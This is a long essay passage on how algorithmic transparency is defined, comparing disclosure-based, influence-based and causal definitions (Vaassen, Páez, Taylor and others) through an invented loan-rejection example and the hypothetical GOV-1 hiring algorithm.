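# How algorithmic transparency is defined: causal explanation, traceability and simulatability

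## What it can mean to call a decision algorithm transparent

Algorithmic transparency, in the loosest sense, is the extent to which people can see or understand how an algorithm arrives at its outputs. The term is mostly used about decision algorithms, which are procedures, usually computer programs, that take in information about a person and return a decision, or a score on which an official or a company then acts. Lenders use them to judge creditworthiness, employers to screen applicants, and public authorities to allocate benefits. Some consist of rules that people wrote by hand. Others are produced by machine learning, in which a training program adjusts a model's settings until its outputs fit a large set of past cases, without anyone having to write down the resulting rule. In both cases, the person about whom the algorithm decides, called the decision subject, may want to know the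 reasons for an unfavourable decision.

In their research review *State of the Evidence*, Valderrama, Hermosilla and Garrido (2023) trace calls for disclosure back to work on web search engines around 2000, and date the popularity of the term "algorithmic transparency" to the mid-2010s. Transparency has since become common in official statements about artificial intelligence. One survey they cite found that it appeared more often than any other principle in 84 documents on AI ethics. Its meaning is much less settled. Valderrama and colleagues found no uniform vocabulary in the literature, and Mittelstadt warns in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* that the field has no broadly agreed definitions of transparency, interpretability or explanation, so his own may contradict other people's.

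### One rejected loan application

An invented example illustrates the differences. A lender receives four pieces of information, called input features, about each applicant: yearly income, existing debt, years in the current job, and postcode. The lender approves a loan if income is at least 40,000 and either debt is under 10,000 or the applicant has spent at least 5 years in the job. The rule does not use postcode, although postcode correlates with income.

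The lender rejects an applicant with an income of 30, a debt of 12 and 2 years in the job. An intervention changes one factor while holding the other causes fixed, to see whether that would have changed the outcome. The table shows the result of each single change, and of two changes made together.

| Change to the application | Income | Debt | Years in job | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 12 | 2 | Rejected |
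| Raise income to 40 | 40 | 12 | 2 | Rejected |
| Cut debt to 9 | 30 | 9 | 2 | Rejected |
| Raise years in job to 5 | 30 | 12 | 5 | Rejected |
| Enter a different postcode | 30 | 12 | 2 | Rejected |
| Raise income to 40 and cut debt to 9 | 40 | 9 | 2 | Approved |
| Raise income to 40 and years in job to 5 | 40 | 12 | 5 | Approved |

No single change, however large, reverses the rejection. An applicant with an income of 400 would still be rejected if they owed 12 and had been in the job for 2 years. Each row also gives a counterfactual, a statement of what would have happened if something had been different. For example, if the applicant had earned 40 and owed 9, the lender would have approved the application.

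Even this simple case is awkward to explain. A letter that gave low income as the reason for the rejection would be accurate but incomplete. An applicant who responded by raising her income to 40 and applied again after a year would be rejected again.

### Secrecy, lack of expertise and complexity

Opacity is the lack of transparency, and Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of it in 2016. The first is secrecy. As Valderrama and colleagues relate her account, organisations may hide how a system works to protect intellectual property or trade and state secrets, to meet legal standards, to preserve privacy, or to stop people from gaming the system. The second is lack of expertise, since most people cannot read code even when it is open to everyone. The third is complexity, where a model handles so many variables at once that even an expert who can see all of it cannot follow what it does.

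The lender's rule is simple enough to understand easily, but it is opaque to the applicant if the lender keeps it confidential. It would still be fairly opaque to an applicant who received only a page of source code. Publishing the rule addresses the secrecy, and a plain-language version helps applicants who lack the expertise to read code. Neither does much to make a trained model understandable when its internal state, as Mittelstadt describes it, can consist of millions of features in a web of dependent behaviours.

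Complexity can also serve as an excuse for not disclosing information. A law article that Strandburg (2026) co-wrote challenges the idea that technical inscrutability is a barrier to transparency, on the grounds that inscrutable algorithms still permit some forms of disclosure. That seems right, since a lender with an unreadable model could still say what data it collects about applicants and how often it turns them down.

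It makes little sense to call an algorithm opaque without saying to whom. The programmer who wrote a lender's rule knows all of it, a branch clerk may know only that income matters, and the applicant may know only the result. Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, defines opacity and transparency relative to a person and treats both as matters of degree.

### Disclosure about a system

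Much of the literature, especially on journalism and government, treats transparency as disclosure by an organisation. Nicholas Diakopoulos, a scholar at the University of Maryland who studied how reporters investigate algorithms, was perhaps the first to use the term "algorithmic transparency" intensively. He and Michael Koliska ran nine focus groups with experts from American news outlets and universities, which led to a definition that many later works repeat. They define algorithmic transparency as disclosing facts about algorithms "to enable monitoring, checking, criticism, or intervention by interested parties".

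They sorted what an organisation might disclose into four layers: the data, the model that transforms it, the inferences the model produces, and the interface through which people encounter the system. In the lender's case, the data layer would cover where the income figures come from and how accurate they are. The model layer is the rule with its thresholds. The inference layer would include error rates, such as the share of approved borrowers who default, and the interface layer would include a notice on the website that an algorithm decides on applications. A summary of the work in the Columbia Journalism Review adds that people are so involved in these systems that a disclosure has to describe their part too, which in this case would include the choice of 40 as a threshold by someone at the lender.

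The British government uses the word in much the same way. The Government Digital Service's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub* describes algorithmic transparency as "being open about how algorithmic tools support decisions". The standard gives public bodies a template for publishing how and why they use such tools. Government departments must use it, subject to a policy on scope and exemptions.

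Scholars disagree about how much disclosure is enough. In *Beyond Algorithmic Disclosure for AI*, Yoo (2024) objects that proposals often concentrate on an algorithm's variables and their weights, when a meaningful regime would also have to cover other things, such as its training data. Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman, whose study of open-records requests in the United States Valderrama and colleagues discuss, want the public to know enough to approve or disapprove of an algorithm's performance. They call this "meaningful transparency" and say that access to source code does not necessarily provide it.

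There is good reason to doubt that disclosure alone gives people understanding. *Revealing Algorithmic Rankers* (2016), a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, uses the US News college ranking as an example. Anyone can learn the ranking's factors and their weights and still be unable to explain why one college ranks above another. Part of the difficulty is surely that a college's rank depends on other colleges' figures as well as its own. The post uses the term "syntactic transparency" for openness in which the rules of operation are more or less apparent. It argues that this doesn't give the ranked, the users of rankings or the public enough understanding, even when the input data are also public.

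Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020), in *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability*, make the more general point that an organisation can be transparent by making information available as it stands, and somebody may then have to do further work to make it intelligible. A partial disclosure can even mislead readers. If the lender published only its list of four input features, a reader might reasonably suspect that the lender marks people down for where they live.

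Some definitions try to close this gap. Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen, a professor at Utrecht University, calls an algorithm transparent when outsiders can access its data and code and people can understand the explanation of its outcomes. His access requirement is met if independent experts can inspect the algorithm, even if it isn't made public.

### Knowledge of what influences a decision

Computer scientists often mean something else by transparency. In *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, Datta, Sen and Zick describe algorithmic transparency as a research area that aims to explain the decisions of algorithmic systems. Within that area, they ask how much inputs influence decisions about individuals or groups.

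They illustrate the question with a moving company that uses an algorithm to help it hire. The algorithm receives each applicant's gender and ability to lift heavy weights. These correlate with each other and with the hiring decisions, so a table of who got hired cannot show which of the two the algorithm uses. The answer may matter a good deal, because a company accused of discrimination might defend a test of strength as a business necessity but could hardly defend a test of gender that way. An intervention can settle the question by changing the entry for gender, leaving the entry for lifting ability alone, and checking whether the decision changes.

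The postcode in the lender's case works the same way. Approval rates differ by postcode because fewer people in poorer areas earn 40, yet changing only the postcode on an application never changes the decision. The difference between areas may well deserve criticism, but it comes about through income.

Experiments of this sort require only black-box access, which Datta and colleagues describe as complete control over a system's inputs and a full view of its outputs. (The term is slightly confusing, because "black box" is also a common name for any model that people cannot understand.) An investigator with black-box access to the lender's rule could submit made-up applications with a debt of 5, raise the income step by step, and see the decision change at 40. But what she learns depends on where she starts. If she began with the rejected applicant's file and changed one entry at a time, she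 would see only rejections and might conclude that the lender rejects everyone.

An algorithm can be fully disclosed without people being able to say what drives its results, as with the college ranking. Black-box testing can reveal what drives a result while the source code stays secret, but in practice it needs somebody's cooperation. Datta and colleagues have in mind an organisation that examines its own system, or an overseer with similar access, and they assume knowledge of the data on which the system operates. An ordinary applicant lacks this access and can only submit one application and see one answer.

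### One decision or the whole system

Questions about influence also differ in scope. Datta and colleagues imagine a police force that uses an algorithm to predict who will commit crimes and sends officers to visit the people it ranks highest. A person who was visited may ask how much race or a recent criminal record influenced the system's decision about her, while an oversight agency may ask how much race influences decisions across the whole population. Answering the agency's question may not answer hers, because an input that matters little on average may have been decisive in her case.

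Other writers draw a related distinction between local and global explanation. As Beaudouin and colleagues use the terms, a local explanation accounts for a particular decision, and a global explanation accounts for how the whole algorithm works. Global explanations can be as thorough as the release of source code and training data, or as loose as Google's overview of how its search engine works. A local explanation may also be partial. Mittelstadt notes that it need not retrace every step, and that pointing to one critically influential feature value can be enough.

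For the lender, the rule with its three thresholds is a complete global explanation. A local explanation of the rejection has to address the specific case of an income of 30, a debt of 12 and 2 years in the job. It is allowed to name just one influential feature, but that is a problem here because no single feature was decisive on its own. Income is the strongest candidate, since every route to approval involves it, yet the applicant whose letter named only income reapplied and was rejected again.

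### Understanding of the training procedure

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) uses "algorithmic transparency" more narrowly than anyone mentioned so far. He defines transparency in general as some understanding of how a model works, and algorithmic transparency as an understanding of the learning algorithm, the procedure that produced the model. His example is the linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results. Mathematicians can prove that training such a model will settle on a unique solution, even for data that nobody has yet seen. Lipton wrote that no one could give a comparable guarantee in advance for the deep neural networks of 2016.

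This property has little to do with the applicant's complaint. If the lender's employees wrote the rule by hand, there was no training, so the property does not apply. If a program instead derived the thresholds from records of past loans, an engineer could prove that the program always finds the best-fitting thresholds without knowing what they are. The applicant could also memorize the thresholds without knowing anything about the program. The engineer's knowledge is useful mainly to whoever retrains the system on next year's loans.

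Mittelstadt uses a different definition. He treats questions about how a model functions, or how it produced a given output, as questions of interpretability, and reserves "transparency" for how people designed, tested and govern the system. By that definition, the work of Datta and colleagues is not about transparency, despite its title. There is no point in arguing over which definition is right, but because they differ, two people can agree or disagree about whether an algorithm is transparent while talking about different properties.

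### Three questions about the rejected applicant

Three definitions of transparency bear most directly on what a person can know about a decision. On the causal definition, which Vaassen defends, the algorithm is transparent to the extent that the applicant is in a position to grasp what caused the rejection, including the fact that avoiding it would have taken a higher income and either less debt or more years in the job. The algorithm is simulatable if a person who has the rule and the applicant's figures could work through them in reasonable time and arrive at "rejected". The decision is traceable if records allow anyone to follow the rejection back to the figures the lender used, the version of the rule then in force, and the people responsible for it.

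Vaassen thinks that the causal account can accommodate most of the finer-grained notions in the field, including traceability and simulatability, but he says so in a footnote and adds that he cannot argue for it there. The lender's case suggests that the claim needs an argument. If the lender kept flawless records of the decision in an archive that the applicant would never see, she would know no more about what caused her rejection than if it had kept none.

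## The philosophical case for defining transparency by causal explanation

When an algorithm turns people down, they want to know why. A standard way to explain why something happened is to name its causes, and Vaassen bases his definition of transparency on this. An AI system is transparent to a person to the extent that she is "in a position to grasp the causal explanations of its outcomes", and opaque to the extent that she is not. Several terms in this definition need explaining before we can judge it.

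### Causes as things that make a difference

Vaassen thinks most philosophical accounts of causal explanation would serve his purpose, and he takes James Woodward's interventionist account as a starting point. On this account, X causally explains Y if and only if changing X, while leaving the other causes alone, goes along with changes in Y or in the chance of Y. In Vaassen's example, poor references explain the rejection of a job application if the application would have succeeded with better references and everything else the same.

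No single change to the rejected loan applicant's application reverses the decision. Read strictly, the test therefore implies that neither her income, nor her debt, nor her years in the job explain the rejection, which can't be right. The obvious repair is to test each cause while holding the others fixed at values other than their actual ones. With debt fixed at 9, raising income from 30 to 40 turns a rejection into an approval, so income counts as a cause. Debt counts too, since cutting it to 9 turns a rejection into an approval when income is 40. Postcode never counts, whatever the other entries are. The account still holds with this repair, but a good explanation of this rejection has to describe how the causes combine rather than only list them.

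A model is a mathematical function, but the rejection it produces is an event. It happened on a particular day because of what somebody entered on a form, and other entries would have prevented it. One might still doubt that explaining it this way is causal, because the step from an income of 30 to "rejected" looks more like arithmetic than like one physical event causing another. *Machine Learning models as Mathematics* names other philosophers who apply the interventionist framework to machine learning (Buijsman, and Watson and Floridi), but observes that accounts of this kind were made primarily for concrete phenomena. Whether we call the explanation causal doesn't seem to matter much. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, also explains decisions by the factors that made a difference to them, and stays neutral on whether such explanations are causal, since philosophers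 have extended the idea of difference-making to noncausal explanation as well.

### What a person has to grasp

In Vaassen's admittedly simplified account, a person must know what caused an outcome and understand how the outcome varies with those causes to grasp a causal explanation. She does not have to know the mechanism, just as people understand that turning a volume switch makes the music louder without knowing anything about amplifiers. For the same reason, a cause need not appear in the code. A trained hiring model may contain no explicit mention of reference letters, or of what makes one convincing, but the letters are still causes of its decisions if changing them changes the decisions.

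Plenty of true causal information is useless to the person receiving it. Vaassen imagines telling an unsuccessful applicant that her application activated node 64879508, which activated a second node and inhibited a third, and that this pattern leads to a rejection. Telling her that she got a rejection letter because she applied would be equally true and equally unhelpful.

The words "in a position to" make transparency depend on what a person could grasp, whether or not she does. A clear letter from the lender makes the decision transparent even to an applicant who throws it away unread. Vaassen does not say how much effort or schooling the phrase allows for. It is unclear, for example, whether an applicant is now in a position to grasp the lender's rule if she could work it out by taking a statistics course and then spending a year on the lender's published figures.

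The idea that transparency comes in degrees is similarly loose. A person may understand only some of a system's outcomes, and may know only some of the causes of a single outcome. Vaassen does not explain how to combine these two kinds of partial understanding, so the definition does not settle whether a clerk who knows that income matters in every case understands more of the system than an applicant who knows everything about her own case.

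Explanations can also come before the decision. An adviser might warn a candidate that any application she makes now will fail because she lacks a degree. The warning gives the cause of a rejection that may never happen. Vaassen calls such explanations hypothetical, and a student choosing her courses needs this kind. Because his definition covers them, he thinks it would be misleading to classify it as one about "post hoc" explanation, the field's term for explaining an output after the fact.

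Whether a system counts as opaque depends partly on who is expected to understand it. In *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, Søgaard (2024) offers a rival definition based on what experts can explain. He calls a network that passes its inputs through many layers of simple calculations inference-opaque when experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it gives a certain output for a certain input. He calls it training-opaque when they cannot say how the training data led to its settings. Vaassen counts the lender's secret rule as opaque to every applicant who cannot see it. If Søgaard's standard were extended to hand-written rules, the same rule would not be opaque, because an expert who inspected it would quickly understand it.

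The two definitions also disagree in the opposite direction. If the owner of a huge network tested it thoroughly and published which qualifications affect its decisions, applicants could know a good deal about what causes them. The network would still be inference-opaque, since Søgaard argues that size alone is enough for that. His definition is more useful to an engineer choosing what type of model to build, while Vaassen's is more useful to decision subjects.

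### GOV-1 and the argument from autonomy

Vaassen's main argument is that transparency matters because it gives people causal explanations, which they value for helping them predict and affect what goes on around them. Someone who knows she was turned down for a job because of weak references can expect to miss out on similar jobs until she gets better references, and she knows what to work on. Without such knowledge about life-changing decisions, people have less autonomy, by which Vaassen means the ability to shape their lives according to their own plans.

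He invents an algorithm called GOV-1 to separate this concern from the usual complaints. GOV-1 handles all applications for government jobs and needs only an accurate questionnaire from each applicant. It selects better candidates than any team of humans, any competing algorithm or any combination of these. Applicants can demand that a non-AI system consider their case, the government takes responsibility for GOV-1's mistakes, and people trust the algorithm. But it is unclear how GOV-1 weighs the questionnaire answers. A student who hopes to work for the government cannot tell whether to aim for high grades or a place on an exchange programme, or whether she was wrong to give up her student union role for an extra maths credit. She also can't sensibly weigh this career against having a family or learning the sitar, because she does not know what it would demand of her.

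The example isolates the problem, since an algorithm can be reliable, fair and open to challenge while the student still doesn't know how to qualify. Vaassen adds that this weakens her responsibility for the result, because responsibility requires a reliable connection between intending an outcome and bringing it about. He also thinks the field has neglected the problem. Langer and colleagues reviewed more than 100 texts on explainable AI and listed 28 things people want from it, but Vaassen says the list omits the ability of decision subjects to influence outcomes.

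It is less clear that GOV-1 supports the *definition*. Vaassen writes that, on his account, opacity and a lack of knowledge about how to manipulate outcomes are "definitionally inseparable". The link between opacity and autonomy then follows from the definition, so it cannot also be evidence for it. Someone who defines transparency as the publication of source code could accept everything Vaassen says about GOV-1 and reply that the student's lack of guidance is bad but is not what they mean by a lack of transparency. The case shows that a certain kind of knowledge is valuable to decision subjects, whatever one calls it. Vaassen might not mind, since he says his goal is to pick out a moral concern, not to capture every nuance of the field's terminology.

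The argument gives the definition some indirect support, because it is a reason to prefer causal knowledge to mere prediction. Approval rates at the lender differ by postcode. A person who knew only those rates could guess the lender's decisions better than chance, but might waste a lot of money moving house because they would not know whether postcode affects the decisions. If transparency is meant to let people plan, it should involve causes. Simulatability does almost as well by this standard, however. Students who could run a copy of GOV-1 on imaginary questionnaires could plan too, although they would have to find the causes by trial and error.

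A person can also know what caused a decision without being able to change it, as when an applicant learns that she was rejected because of her age. Taylor thinks that such knowledge still serves autonomy, because a person whose insurer refuses a request over a pre-existing condition can look for another insurer or vote for changes to the healthcare system. That is reasonable, but these actions are very different from affecting the algorithm's outcome. Taylor accepts that some readers may prefer to call the good that such knowledge serves "goal seeking".

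Transparency need not always take priority over other concerns. Vaassen notes that if people learned that GOV-1 rewards membership of a debate club, students might join only to get a job, the clubs might become worse at teaching people to argue, and membership would then be a worse sign of a good candidate. Openness could also help those who can afford whatever the algorithm rewards, such as an expensive private university. Lara (2025), in *Personal autonomy as an ethical foundation for opaque algorithmic decision systems*, likewise accepts that opacity in principle erodes autonomy, but argues that a lack of explanations may sometimes be justified. These reasons to want less transparency in some cases do not count against defining it causally.

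### Páez's case for giving up on explanation

Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, rejects causal explanation as the route to understanding opaque models. One of his reasons is that the value of an explanation depends on its audience, and a parole officer will never have a computer scientist's expertise. Another is that explanation does not guarantee trust, which also depends on a person's interests and how much risk she will accept. Vaassen can agree with both points, because his definition is relative to a person and does not mention trust.

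Páez's other, more threatening reason is that scientific explanations have to be true. He thinks nobody can meet this condition for a deep neural network, because no one can trace its successes and failures to particular causal paths in its hidden layers. He argues that understanding has a less strict truth requirement. A subway map helps passengers understand the network even though it shows the wrong distances between stations. A simple model that approximates a complicated one can help in the same way, provided people know where it is inaccurate.

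This objection has little force against an interventionist. A causal explanation in Woodward's style consists of truths about how the output would have differed if the inputs had differed, so it does not have to follow a path through hidden layers. Anyone who can run the system can find these truths one at a time by changing an input and running it again. Páez adds that many such models involve randomness, but he locates it in data selection, training and evaluation. Once trained, an ordinary classifier always gives the same output for the same input. If a classifier does not, the interventionist can describe how changing the inputs would change the chance of a decision.

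Páez's objection to adjusting a model's inputs and watching its outputs is better. He says that to understand why something happened, a person must be able to answer what-if questions about it. A man who has heard on television that greenhouse gases warm the earth knows why it is warming, but he doesn't understand why if he has no idea what a massive volcanic eruption would do to the temperature. Páez thinks that people who tinker with a model in this way are not much better off. Their generalisations have "a very weak inductive base", whereas true counterfactual reasoning is based on knowledge of how the model works.

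The base is weaker for systems with more inputs. If each of the lender's four inputs could take only two values, there would be 16 possible applications, and an investigator could test them all in an afternoon. With 100 such inputs, there would be 2<sup>100</sup>, roughly a 1 followed by 30 zeros. The investigator could test only a tiny fraction of these, and any general claim she made about the system would assume that the untested cases resemble the tested ones. Páez is therefore right that experiments with inputs may not provide an understanding of a large system as a whole. But an applicant who asks whether two more years in the job would have changed her result is asking about one file, and a single run of the system is enough to find out.

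### Explanations that nobody can understand

Vaassen refers readers to two other papers instead of answering Páez directly. In the first, *What is Interpretability?* (2020), Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher argue that neural networks are as explainable as anything else in science. They defend this under four established accounts of explanation, and their central claim is that an explanation remains an explanation however complex it becomes.

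Under the deductive-nomological account, the oldest of the four, one explains an event by deducing it from general laws and particular facts. Erasmus and colleagues apply this to a network with 18 layers that sorts mammograms into four classes of breast density. To explain why the network put an image in a certain class, a researcher would list the image's numerical values, the network's structure, all its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the rule that the network picks the most probable class, and then deduce the classification from these. Such an explanation would be extremely hard to understand. They regard this as a failure of understanding, which varies from person to person, and their remedy is interpretation, which they define as producing a more understandable explanation from the original one.

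Vaassen needs more than this. Woodward's account is not one of the four, and Erasmus and colleagues set it aside because it asks for deeper or more satisfying explanations, which they think has no bearing on whether something is explainable. More importantly, if transparency requires grasp, an explanation that nobody can understand contributes nothing to it. A patient given the full list of weights would find the mammogram network about as opaque as before. In the second paper, *Interpretability and Unification* (2022), Erasmus and Brunet reply to Prasetya, not to Páez. Prasetya had objected in *ANNs and Unifying Explanations* that the original four accounts left out another, on which science explains by deriving many phenomena from a few patterns of argument.

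Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, has since called the claim that opaque systems are scientifically explainable "either trivial or false". It is trivial if the explanation is just whatever produced the output, known or unknown, and false if it means that someone can always write down a true account of what produced it. He points out that the deductive account requires general laws, while a list of one network's weights describes a particular object. That seems a fair objection. He also argues that nobody can verify the weights, since there is no direct access to the hidden layers and many different settings would perform equally well. I think he is wrong about this, because a company that runs a network has the weights in a file and can read every one, even if the equally good alternatives make them hard to work out from the training data.

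Páez's position is closer to Vaassen's than the dispute suggests. Páez proposes judging whether someone understands a system by how successfully she uses it, and Vaassen values causal explanations because they help people get what they want. They differ mainly on whose success counts. For example, a bank clerk may use a scoring system very successfully while the applicants have no idea how to meet its criteria.

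### Whether people meet the same standard

Another objection to demands for transparency is that they hold machines to a higher standard than people. In 2019 Zerilli and three co-authors argued that human decision-making is also far from transparent. A committee may tell a rejected candidate that her references were unconvincing, but it doesn't describe what happened in its members' brains when they made the decision.

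Vaassen can accept most of this. He asks only what makes a difference to the outcome, and a panel of inscrutable civil servants could threaten the student's autonomy just as much as GOV-1 does. But he would not always settle for the reasons decision-makers cite. A hiring committee may systematically mark down candidates with foreign-sounding names without any member intending to. An explanation in terms of the members' beliefs and goals would then miss the names as a cause of the rejections. By the causal definition, many human decisions are probably rather opaque.

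Günther and Kasirzadeh go further and argue that it would be justified to hold algorithms to a higher standard than humans. Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, argues that human decisions are sometimes more transparent than algorithmic ones, because when a person gives a reason, doing so changes how that person behaves afterwards.

His evidence comes partly from experiments that others use to show how little people know about their own choices. Johansson and colleagues asked participants to pick the more attractive of two faces, secretly switched the pictures, and asked them to justify their choice. Most did not notice the switch and gave reasons for a choice they had not made. In follow-up studies, participants who chose again between the same faces kept picking the one they had defended. Strandberg and colleagues found a similar effect with opinions about policy.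 Participants still held the switched opinion a week later, especially if they had given reasons for it. The reasons people gave seem to have shaped their later choices, even though they did not explain the original ones.

Peters contrasts this with software that explains the decisions of a separate black-box model. If the model uses ethnicity to predict who will reoffend, but the software names age, which correlates with ethnicity, the explanation is wrong. It will stay wrong until a programmer notices, because the software has no influence on the model. A recruiter who says she rejected someone for a lack of experience, however, has committed herself to that standard, and her colleagues are likely to object if she then hires an equally inexperienced candidate.

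If Peters is right, the recruiter's reason could be a true hypothetical explanation of the next rejection, which is the kind future applicants need, even if it is a false explanation of the last one. But his evidence that people usually go on to act consistently with the reasons they give is thin. He relies on the rarity of accusations of inconsistency, although rejected candidates normally see only their own cases and so have no basis for making one. Peters also knows of no study that compares how well human and AI explanations predict later decisions. He appropriately claims only that human decisions are *sometimes* more transparent.

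### Causes without reasons

A recruiter has reasons for her decisions, even if she misreports them, but it is doubtful whether a model has any. In *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, Graff (2025) argues against several authors who think that explanation methods reveal a model's reasons, including Zerilli (2022), who is concerned with explanations that purport to justify automated decisions. On one view, reasons are causal states or dispositions of the decision-maker, and Graff finds it unclear how the states of a black-box model could ground the normative attitudes that go with having a reason. On another view, giving a reason means showing the decision in a positive light from the decision-maker's perspective, which requires a decision-maker with recognisable concerns and beliefs. Graff says black-box models lack these. He concludes that these explanations are better thought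 of as causal, and that describing them as reasons may lead people to rely on them too much.

This supports Vaassen's definition, but it also shows a limit of causal explanation. Taylor describes a mortgage applicant who learns that her lack of a long loan history made the difference in the bank's decision. She might reasonably ask why it did. A long loan history may be a sign that someone uses credit responsibly, or it may matter only because it correlates with affluence, which would arguably be less fair and could entrench inequality. The answer hardly matters for planning her next application, but it matters a lot for judging whether the bank treated her fairly.

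Taylor thinks the applicant needs a reason here. A causal account can supply part of what she wants by explaining how loan history came to carry weight, including the role of the people who chose the data and the target they trained the model to predict. But this explains only where the rule came from, and an applicant could know nothing about that and still know exactly how the rule affects her.

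### Whether anyone can supply the explanations

Taylor's more basic worry is that difference-makers may be impossible to extract from complex systems. An explanation that exists only in principle would not help, since people need to be able to use it. Institutions would also be burdened with far more scrutiny than bank managers ever faced. Taylor raises these points against a legal or moral right to explanation, and recommends judging automated systems by their outcomes instead. For example, a system that consistently privileges the rich is objectionable whether or not anyone can explain how it reaches its decisions.

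Vaassen agrees that whether explanations are available is an open empirical question, and says it needs in-depth investigation case by case. Methods that look only at inputs and outputs leave out detail, and in the worst case they mistake a correlation for a cause. He replies that every explanation leaves out an enormous amount, so a method should be judged by whether it is reliable where people use it. Taylor's doubt is not an objection to the definition, because if nobody can find out what makes a difference to a system's decisions, the causal definition correctly classifies the system as opaque.

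A focus on outcomes would not help the student who wants a government job either. By stipulation, GOV-1 makes better selections than anyone else could, so it would pass an audit of its outcomes, but she would still not know what to study. Taylor admits that it is unclear how well outcomes can serve the various purposes of explanation, and autonomy looks like the hardest one to serve.

### The footnote on traceability and simulatability

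In a footnote, Vaassen claims without argument that his account can capture most of the field's finer-grained notions. He names traceability and simulatability, and cites Lipton's essay as an example of where such notions appear. He adds that his arguments hold whether or not this claim is true, and they do, because nothing about GOV-1 depends on how the causal definition relates to the others.

Lipton is a good source for simulatability but an odd one for traceability. Páez summarises Lipton's division of transparency as simulatability, which concerns the model as a whole; decomposability, which concerns its parameters; and algorithmic transparency, which concerns the learning algorithm. Traceability is not on this list and is easier to find in policy documents. For example, the EU's 2019 guidelines for trustworthy AI, which Vaassen quotes elsewhere in the paper, require that people can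 understand and trace an AI system's decisions.

He also leaves open what it means to "capture" a notion. He could mean that any decision that is traceable or simulatable for someone is also causally transparent to her, which a single counterexample would refute. Or he could mean only that the other notions can be defined in causal terms, which is much easier to satisfy. A record that links a rejection to an income of 30 and a debt of 12 records some of its causes, so one can describe traceability in causal terms. But an official who follows that record back learns which figures the lender used, and may still not know what the lender would have decided with different ones.

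## Which pathways from input to outcome are worth knowing

An official who traces the loan rejection back through the lender's records could list many of its causes. The applicant earned 30 and owed 12, a clerk entered both figures, the server had power, and somebody founded the lender. Nobody would put all of these in a letter to the applicant. If transparency means being in a position to grasp causal explanations, people need some way to select which causes an explanation should include.

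An influence pathway is a route by which a change in an input, or in a person's circumstances, changes the algorithm's outcome. Vaassen objects that opaque algorithms hide the "salient" ways of affecting their outcomes. He does not define the word, but we can call a pathway salient if it matters enough to a given person, for a given purpose, to belong in an explanation. His examples suggest several tests of salience.

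### How widely a pathway holds

Vaassen imagines that having a Twitter handle without numerals increases a candidate's chances of getting a job by 0.02 percent if she is a Caucasian woman with a law degree from a foreign university, and makes no difference to anyone else. He contrasts this with a university degree, which every candidate needs except those who score above 150 on an IQ test and can show that they staunchly refuse to believe conspiracy theories. He thinks applicants should know about the degree and can ignore the handle, because people who want to plan need to know which changes in the input robustly go along with changes in the output.

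But the handle's effect is tiny as well as narrow. Suppose it raised the same group's chances from 5 percent to 60. The pathway would be just as fragile, yet a woman in that group would be foolish to ignore it. The pathway in the original example therefore seems not worth knowing largely because its effect is so small.

Woodward (2006), in *Sensitive and Insensitive Causation*, defines robustness more exactly, calling a causal claim insensitive, or stable, to the extent that it would still hold if the background circumstances were different. He takes an example of a sensitive claim from David Lewis, in which a strong letter of recommendation gets someone a job. The person who would have got the job works elsewhere, displacing somebody else, and so on. As a result, people meet different partners and have children who would not otherwise have existed. Those children eventually die, so their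 deaths depend on the letter, but many small changes in circumstances would have broken the connection. A point-blank shooting, by contrast, would kill its victim in almost any circumstances.

Which background changes matter depends partly on people's interests. Woodward notes that economists don't usually care whether a generalisation would still hold after surgery on consumers' brains, but they do care whether it would hold if consumers had different information. To address the worry that this is subjective, he suggests that people specify a set of changes and ask whether the claim holds under them.

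In the lender example, the stability of the income pathway depends on which applicants are considered. An income of 40 secures a loan for anyone who owes less than 10 or has spent at least 5 years in the job. If nine in ten applicants meet at least one of these conditions, the pathway is very stable across all applicants. On its own, though, it doesn't help the rejected applicant, who meets neither condition.

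Blanchard, Vasilyeva and Lombrozo (2018), in *Stability, Breadth and Guidance*, distinguish two virtues that philosophers had treated as one, called stability. A causal generalisation has more breadth if it holds in a wider range of circumstances, and more guidance if it specifies the circumstances in which it holds. For example, "high cholesterol causes heart disease" gains guidance, but not breadth, if it specifies low-density cholesterol, the harmful kind. Which virtue matters more depends on the goal. A scientist who wants to reduce pulmonary embolisms across a population needs a broad cause such as thrombosis, while one designing a test for pregnant women needs to know exactly when pregnancy leads to an embolism.

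"Raise your income to 40" is broad advice, and the applicant who followed it was rejected again. She needed guidance, which would have included the condition about debt or years in the job. Broad advice is more useful to a school-leaver who has no idea what she will earn or owe. Vaassen's description of the Twitter handle gives good guidance because he says exactly whom the handle helps.

Stability explains why it is unhelpful to tell an applicant that she got a rejection letter because she applied. If she hadn't applied, she would have received no letter in almost any circumstances. But Woodward argues that people care more about whether the cause would still produce the effect in other circumstances. Applying often wouldn't lead to rejection, since the same person with more income and less debt would have got the loan.

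However, a perfectly stable explanation may still be useless. Vaassen imagines sending an applicant a list of activated nodes. If that pattern of nodes always leads to a rejection, the list describes a cause that works in every circumstance, but the applicant would learn nothing from it.

### How finely to describe a cause

The problem with the list of nodes is its level of description. One can describe a system by its hardware, down to the electrons, by the mathematics of its algorithm, by how engineers developed it, or by how its outputs vary with its inputs. Vaassen thinks that inputs and outputs are easier to learn about than the rest, and that applicants are unlikely to need full physical or design details. But he denies that any one level is always right. Even a decision-maker's own reasons can leave out a robust cause, such as the hiring committee's unnoticed bias against foreign-sounding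 names.

Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, distinguishes choosing between separate factors from choosing how finely to describe one factor. A wet road and an angry driver are separate causes of a car crash, whereas "50 miles per hour" and "over 30 miles per hour" describe the same cause more or less finely. In the lender's case, income and debt are separate factors, while "an income of 30" and "an income below 40" both describe income, and the second, coarser description is more helpful to the applicant.

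It is hard to say in general why some causes explain an outcome better than others. One proposal is that a good explanation cites a cause just specific enough for its effect. If a pigeon trained to peck at anything red pecks at a scarlet target, "red" should explain the peck better than "scarlet". Franklin-Hall objects that this depends on the alternatives. If the only alternative to scarlet is cyan, scarlet correlates with pecking as well as red does.

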